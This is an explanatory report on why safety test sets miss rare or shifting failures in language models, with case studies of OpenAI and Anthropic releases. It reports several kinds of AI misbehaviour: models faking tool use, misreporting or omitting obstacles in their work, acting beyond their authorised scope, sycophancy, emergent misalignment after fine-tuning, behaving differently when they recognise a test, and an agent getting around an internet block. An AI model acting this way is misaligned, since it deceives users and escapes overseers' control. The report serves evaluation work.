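Suppose the *n* cases in a test run are independent random draws from the requests users send, and each has probability *p* of failing. All of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
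|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 1,000-case test run, but it happens about 100 times a day in a system that handles a million daily requests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of tests needed to see such a failure as ln(1/η)/ε, where ε is the failure rate and η is the accepted chance of missing it. With ε at one in 10,000 and η at 5%, that is about 30,000 tests.

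Comparing two versions is even harder. If an update makes a failure ten times as common, from once in 100,000 requests to once in 10,000, the old version has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 cases and the new one has a 90% chance. Rerunning the same 1,000 prompts at the next release gives no new information about prompts outside the set.

A plain count of failures discards some information, because a prompt that the model refused may have come close to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain:

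1. For each test prompt, measure the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful output, using its token probabilities or repeated samples.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

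Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the harmful output 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The line then predicts 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. That is a wide margin of error for a release gate, but a forecast of 13% would still be a good reason to hold a release that had passed every test. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

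### Tests that don't resemble use

The 3/*n* bound depends on the same assumption, which teams usually violate on purpose by filling a golden set with difficult and dangerous prompts. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

The paper also proves a minimum for the resulting error. Suppose a condition occurs in one test request in 10,000 but in one real request in ten, and two models behave identically except that one always fails under that condition and the other never does. After 1,000 tests drawn from the test distribution, any estimate of the real failure rate will be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points, averaged over the two models. No statistical method can reduce this minimum, because the condition usually won't occur in any of the 1,000 tests.

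The most direct remedy is to test on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and the researchers use automated graders to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check those estimates.

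OpenAI compared the simulation with a fixed set of difficult prompts from its system cards. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The fixed set was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison is small, since the fixed set covers only nine kinds of prohibited content, and OpenAI was judging its own method, but it is unusually direct evidence that a fixed set can show a model improving while its behaviour with users gets worse.

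For GPT-5.4, the simulation's rate estimates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

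Replaying past conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. It can also miss rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often rare failures occur by other means, but its estimates vary substantially depending on which prompts are assumed to be typical.

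Most people outside OpenAI have no ChatGPT logs. Williams and colleagues tried making predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. A company with its own product can replay its own traffic if its users have agreed.

### Refusals that change with sampling

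A failure can also be rare on an ordinary prompt. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time when its tokens are sampled. With greedy decoding, it may refuse every time, because the tokens that begin a refusal score highest. A golden-set test that uses greedy decoding to get repeatable results would then miss the other 5%. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 5% with one sampled answer, 64% with 20 and 95% with 59.

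In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. They compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
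| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts all requests that can fail, including many that fail very rarely. The counts also depend on the model grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to fail at least once. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader's error rate on Olmo's answers is at most about one in 50,000. Grader mistakes therefore probably don't explain the Llama results, unless the grader is less accurate on answers in Llama's style.

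The overall failure rate can hide prompts that only sometimes produce unsafe answers. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts through a Qwen model, first five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Some of the additional prompts are probably false alarms, because when one of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, about 19% of those the grader had marked as failures were acceptable.

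*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater cautions that repeated answers from one server may not be independent, and that the true uncertainty is then larger than the formulas give.

Ordinary variation in temperature or random seed can change a safety verdict. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A model grader labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows the share that changed between seeds at a single temperature.

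| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The changes at temperature 0 come from numerical noise and from the grader. Much of the instability was in requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to a request got the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable, but with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

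Newer hosted models also vary. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared sampling configurations on models including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement on individual prompts was only moderate to good, at 0.48 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But for eight of the models, the overall jailbreak success rate changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so a gate on that rate would have detected almost none of the variation.

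The effect of sampling temperature on safety varies between models, and a higher temperature doesn't always lead to more harm. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), high temperatures weaken refusals on prompts that a model would refuse under greedy decoding. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found higher average harm at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0 for every Llama-based model it tested, but no clear difference for Mistral-based ones. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one OLMo model's unsafe rate on a standard test set stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to a temperature of 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. Larsen saw the least full compliance at 1.0, perhaps because some answers had become incoherent. A team therefore has to test at the temperature its product uses.

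### How many samples, and where to spend them

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones, to find the verdict each prompt usually gets. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, its usual verdict is a refusal, and three samples would include a failure only 14% of the time.

Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were worth testing that heavily. They trained a classifier on the five-answer results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Deeper testing of the top 10% found 25% of the hidden failures in the Qwen model and 19% in a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Picking the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well for Qwen.

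This sort of adaptive testing works because failures cluster. Srivastava shows that when dangerous inputs are scattered at random, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers gives no advantage. Even with Qwen, three quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top 10%.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal numbers so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give it. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.02%. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling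 while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

The estimate also applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewordings of a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a team needs to vary the wording as well as sample repeatedly.

Another approach is to make the product behave more like the test. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a system that starts an answer with greedy decoding and checks whether it opens with a refusal before sampling at high temperature. A greedy golden-set test would then better reflect what users see, but only for prompts that greedy decoding refuses.

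### Side effects of training

A team that fine-tunes a model on one subject is likely to test it on that subject, but the harm can appear on other subjects. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Kaplan reviews the main findings.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found a similar loss after training on general question-answering data, a subject the models already knew. When the researchers kept the questions but used answers written by one of the base models, most of the loss disappeared. They conclude that the loss comes from the new content, not the training process itself. Safety scores also varied among models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, so a team that retrains with a new seed can't rely on the old version's passing result.

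Training a model on a narrow harmful task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little effect when the examples presented the code as teaching material.

Later work, also summarised by Kaplan, suggests that the effect is uneven and often small. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the fine-tuning. At a rate of 0.68%, a slice of 100 unrelated questions would have about an even chance of producing at least one bad answer. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format, as many automated products do. Qwen 2.5 models were largely unaffected by fine-tuning on insecure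 code, but Nghiem and colleagues found that bad medical advice made one of them misaligned.

A golden set made up only of chat prompts can also miss misalignment that remains after safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on its coding tasks during training and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

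Teams therefore need to run the whole safety set after any fine-tune, including some agent tasks and prompts on subjects unrelated to the training data. The set would still often miss side effects that occur at Dickson's rate, and harm in subjects it doesn't cover.

### Conditions the test never sets

A product's behaviour can change without further training. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 is rounded to 0.33. Most weights change slightly, and these rounding errors change the logits.

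Like ordinary rounding errors, the score shifts caused by quantisation can replace a refusal with a harmful answer when the two are nearly tied. Prompts with a wider gap between the leading answers keep their old output, so a general quality score may hardly change. A team should run the safety slices of its test set on the quantised model that users will get, since results from the full-precision model may not hold for it.

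Long conversations are difficult to store as test cases because the stored replies come from the old model. Suppose a man has stopped his medication, and the golden set holds ten turns of his conversation with the old model, which kept urging him to call his doctor. The new model writes only the eleventh reply. In real use, it would have written the earlier replies too, and by then it might have congratulated him five times for stopping. The stored history therefore makes the test easier than real use. Letting the new model hold the whole conversation with a simulated patient would avoid this, but then the test depends on how realistic the simulation is.

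A model's behaviour over long conversations can also change without notice. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Abbas and colleagues argue that testing the model alone leaves out much of the product. An assistant may retrieve the wrong memory or an outdated document, or pass a difficult request to a weaker model. A system close to its capacity may shorten the conversation or switch off a safety check. They don't measure how often this happens, but the first case is easy to construct, and a test that starts with an empty memory would miss it. For example, a patient mentions in March that she is a nurse, the assistant saves this, and in June it gives her dosing advice that it would refuse to give other patients.

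Tools also complicate testing, because an unreleased agent can't safely run on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools for coding agents at OpenAI. Another model tried to tell which of two runs was real and which was simulated. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Keeping the original run's failures in the simulation matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehaviour.

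A team can also easily leave some languages untested. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, English was the least safe language in 6 of 16 standard model configurations. In the other 10, an English-only test would have overstated the model's safety in at least one other language.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a test covers five languages, three temperatures, three conversation lengths, two levels of precision, memory on or off, and reasoning on or off, which mattered a lot in Kaplan's experiment. That makes 360 configurations, or 180,000 runs for a set of 500 prompts. A common shortcut in software testing is to choose configurations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here 15 configurations are enough, which cuts the total to 7,500 runs. However, this can miss a failure that needs three particular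 settings at once, such as a long conversation in Korean with reasoning off.

### Prompts that look like tests

Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and golden-set prompts often look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the runs from each traditional test set as tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It also wrongly identified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much damage as the others, though Kaplan could not rule out some effect.

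Replayed conversations look far more natural. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of test recognition in them, and each occurred at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real traffic. A new model can still differ from the old one in how well it recognises tests, and this difference may account for part of an apparent improvement in a golden-set score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that telling a model it is under observation, rather than telling it that it is not, often changes its sampled answers much more than its greedy ones.

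### Gradual rollout and monitoring

Some failures will appear only in use, so many teams release a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a product gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests then happens about once a day, instead of the 100 times a day it would happen in a full release. After three days, there is a 95% chance it has happened at least once.

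Someone still has to notice a safety regression once it appears in live traffic. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. At 1% of traffic, it raises about ten false alarms and one real one a day. False alarms vary by about three from day to day, so a graph of daily alerts won't show the regression, and people have to read the flagged answers. At full traffic, the same monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones a day.

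A short trial also misses harms that take weeks to develop, problems in uses that early customers don't have, and attacks by people who haven't yet started work on the new version. User feedback is a weak safeguard against an assistant that tells people what they want to hear, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed in 2025.

If monitoring uses the same model grader as the golden-set test, both will miss any kind of harmful answer that the grader consistently mistakes for a safe one. People can find these answers by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but only if the failure is common enough to appear in the sample.

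## Releases that passed their tests and then failed

OpenAI and Anthropic have each explained in detail how releases that had passed their tests went wrong in use. OpenAI says its failure raised safety concerns. Anthropic's two incidents were losses of quality, which the company doesn't present as safety problems, but a weakened refusal could get past the same tests in the same way. The developers' three accounts give almost no test scores, so outsiders can't check how close each release came to failing its tests.

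### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says this can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

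The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal, a rating that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. The new signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

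OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the combined model.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on stored datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations that can block a release | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
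| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added their work to that process. It therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well, and it chose to launch.

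OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

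OpenAI doesn't discuss whether a golden-set test would have caught the update, so the rest of this paragraph is analysis. A hash comparison would have failed on nearly every long answer, as it would after any retraining, so it couldn't have distinguished this update from a good one. A tolerance test would have needed a score that changes when the model becomes more sycophantic, and OpenAI had no such score in its release process. Adding more mathematics and coding questions would have measured those skills more precisely, but not sycophancy.

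A small set of relevant test prompts might have been enough to catch the regression. Suppose OpenAI had stored 20 prompts like the one from the man who has stopped taking his medication, and a grader had checked whether each answer encouraged a risky plan. If five of the 20 went from pass to fail after the update and none went from fail to pass, the one-sided paired test would give a p-value of about 0.03. OpenAI could have foreseen the need for such prompts, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

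The A/B test had a different weakness because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the update had also used, in part, to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

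*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes Anthropic's first incident, which involved three bugs in the systems that run Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The incident did not involve a new model.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

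The corrupted tokens began on 25 August, after Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on Google chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the compiler bug, a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. The fault's appearance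 also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

This bug could in principle affect safety, though Anthropic reports no such effect. Suppose the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 95%. If the software drops that token, it samples from the remaining 5%, which may include the start of a harmful answer, even though the weights haven't changed.

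Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and engineers' spot checks, and it releases them to a small group first. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that makes a syntax error and corrects it after seeing the error message can still pass a test of the finished program. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

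Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic initially couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

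Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's by 16 September. It reversed the change behind the corrupted tokens on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters. For the compiler bug, it restored the earlier code and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

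### Why tests away from production missed the routing error

An evaluation that sends its prompts straight to a test server bypasses the router. If that server has the normal configuration, a routing error doesn't change the model's score, however many prompts the evaluation contains.

Testing through the public service would include the router, but the effect on the score would still be small at first. Suppose a wrong server spoils one answer in four. At the initial rate of 0.8%, about four of 500 test prompts would go to the wrong servers, causing one extra failure. At 16%, about 80 would, causing 20 extra failures and lowering the score by 4 points. Each prompt should also start a new session, because if the router treated the whole run as one conversation, it would probably send most of the prompts to the same type of server, and the test would usually show nothing wrong.

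This paragraph is also analysis. Hashing the text would not have isolated the routing error, because ordinary differences in batches and hardware also change the text. A tolerance on the overall score, or a larger golden set, might have caught the error at its peak but probably not in early August. Checking the route itself would have been much more sensitive. If every response were labeled with the server group that produced it, a script could compare that label with the intended one. At an error rate of 0.8%, 570 independent requests have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong label, which is enough to prove the fault.

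A simple rule against Thai characters in answers to English questions would have flagged any test run that contained one. Because the corruption was occasional, more prompts would have helped, but only if they ran on the misconfigured servers. The rule would not have detected the syntax errors, so the team would also have needed to compile or run the generated code.

A test for the compiler bug should check the token-selection step. The software must always keep the most probable token, except in exact ties, so the test needs no tolerance. It must cover the batch sizes and model configurations used in production. Sending golden-set prompts one at a time makes outputs more repeatable, but it would test only a batch size of one and could miss the bug.

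### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default, and on 7 April the company reversed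 the change.

The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make resumed sessions cheaper, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made the software remove it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, and became forgetful and repetitive.

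This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), and staff use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

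The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the exact version the public gets. Changes that could make the model less capable will also get longer trials and a gradual rollout.

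A hash of the configuration would have flagged the lower effort setting, but Anthropic had made that change on purpose and had already seen the loss in quality in its tests. A tolerance test would have blocked the release only if the allowed margin had been smaller than the measured loss. With more test cases, Anthropic could have measured the loss more precisely, but it still would not have known how users would weigh it against a shorter wait.

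One test could have exposed the idle-session bug by moving the clock forward an hour and then continuing for several turns, provided it ran with users' settings. More coding tasks would not have helped if every task began in a new session. The test could have used recorded replies instead of a model. Given the same replies, Claude Code should send the same requests every time, apart from details such as timestamps. A script could canonicalise and hash those requests, and the hashes would differ from the expected ones as soon as the software removed reasoning a second time.

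A broader set of evaluations caught the effect of the prompt line. Detection also depends on the number of cases. Suppose the line made 5% of cases newly fail and 2% newly pass, a net loss of 3 percentage points. By Kaplan's definition of the smallest detectable change, a test would need about 600 cases to detect that loss. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases the evaluation had. One drop among many evaluations could be a false alarm, but this one appeared in both models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

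### How long the faults lasted

The durations in the table run from the start of each rollout to the first fix, except for GPT-4o, where the duration runs to the end of the rollback.

| Change | Time live | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | Early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Routing error | 30 days | Investigation after user complaints |
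| Corrupted tokens | 8 days | Same investigation |
| Compiler bug | 9 or 10 days for Claude Haiku 3.5, longer for Opus 3 | Same investigation, then further complaints about Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | User complaints |
| Idle-session bug | 15 days | Investigation after user complaints |
| Prompt line | 4 days | Broader evaluations during that investigation |

The prompt line was in use only briefly, partly because Anthropic happened to be investigating earlier complaints when it released the line. Overlapping faults can delay a diagnosis. In both of Anthropic's incidents, different faults affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation.

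These times are probably a poor guide to how long a safety regression would last, because people who get the harmful help they asked for have little reason to complain.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI stopped

Internal tests helped stop a release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

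Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. A gate that scored only task completion could have rated this model as an improvement.

Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not say which ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a written account of the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, lists tests of whether the earlier model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users about code or a broken search tool. These tests cover the behaviours Jain described, so they could plausibly be the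 two evaluations, but nothing confirms this.

In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI later paused work with its most capable models. OpenAI said that agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The choice of baseline probably mattered too. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If GPT-6 Astra was the predecessor Jain meant, GPT-6.1 Astra had to match a strong baseline, and the same results might have looked acceptable compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

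In our analysis, a hash would again have added nothing. A tolerance test was useful here because OpenAI was already measuring the behaviours that got worse. OpenAI hasn't published how much they worsened or how many test cases it used, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller golden set would have detected the declines.

OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026 despite a similar problem. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is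 investigating why the models omit obstacles.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which probably measures this. The name also appears in the 7 October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), but not in the contents of the 3 September card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may therefore have added or renamed the test around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though the timing alone doesn't show that this test found the problem.

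Early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that ended too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that OpenAI believes some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements but acknowledges that the user experience still needs work. If so, those reviewers had judged a different version from the one the public received. A golden-set test can also end up covering a different version if a developer changes the model after the final run, so the developer has to rerun the test even when the late change is an improvement.
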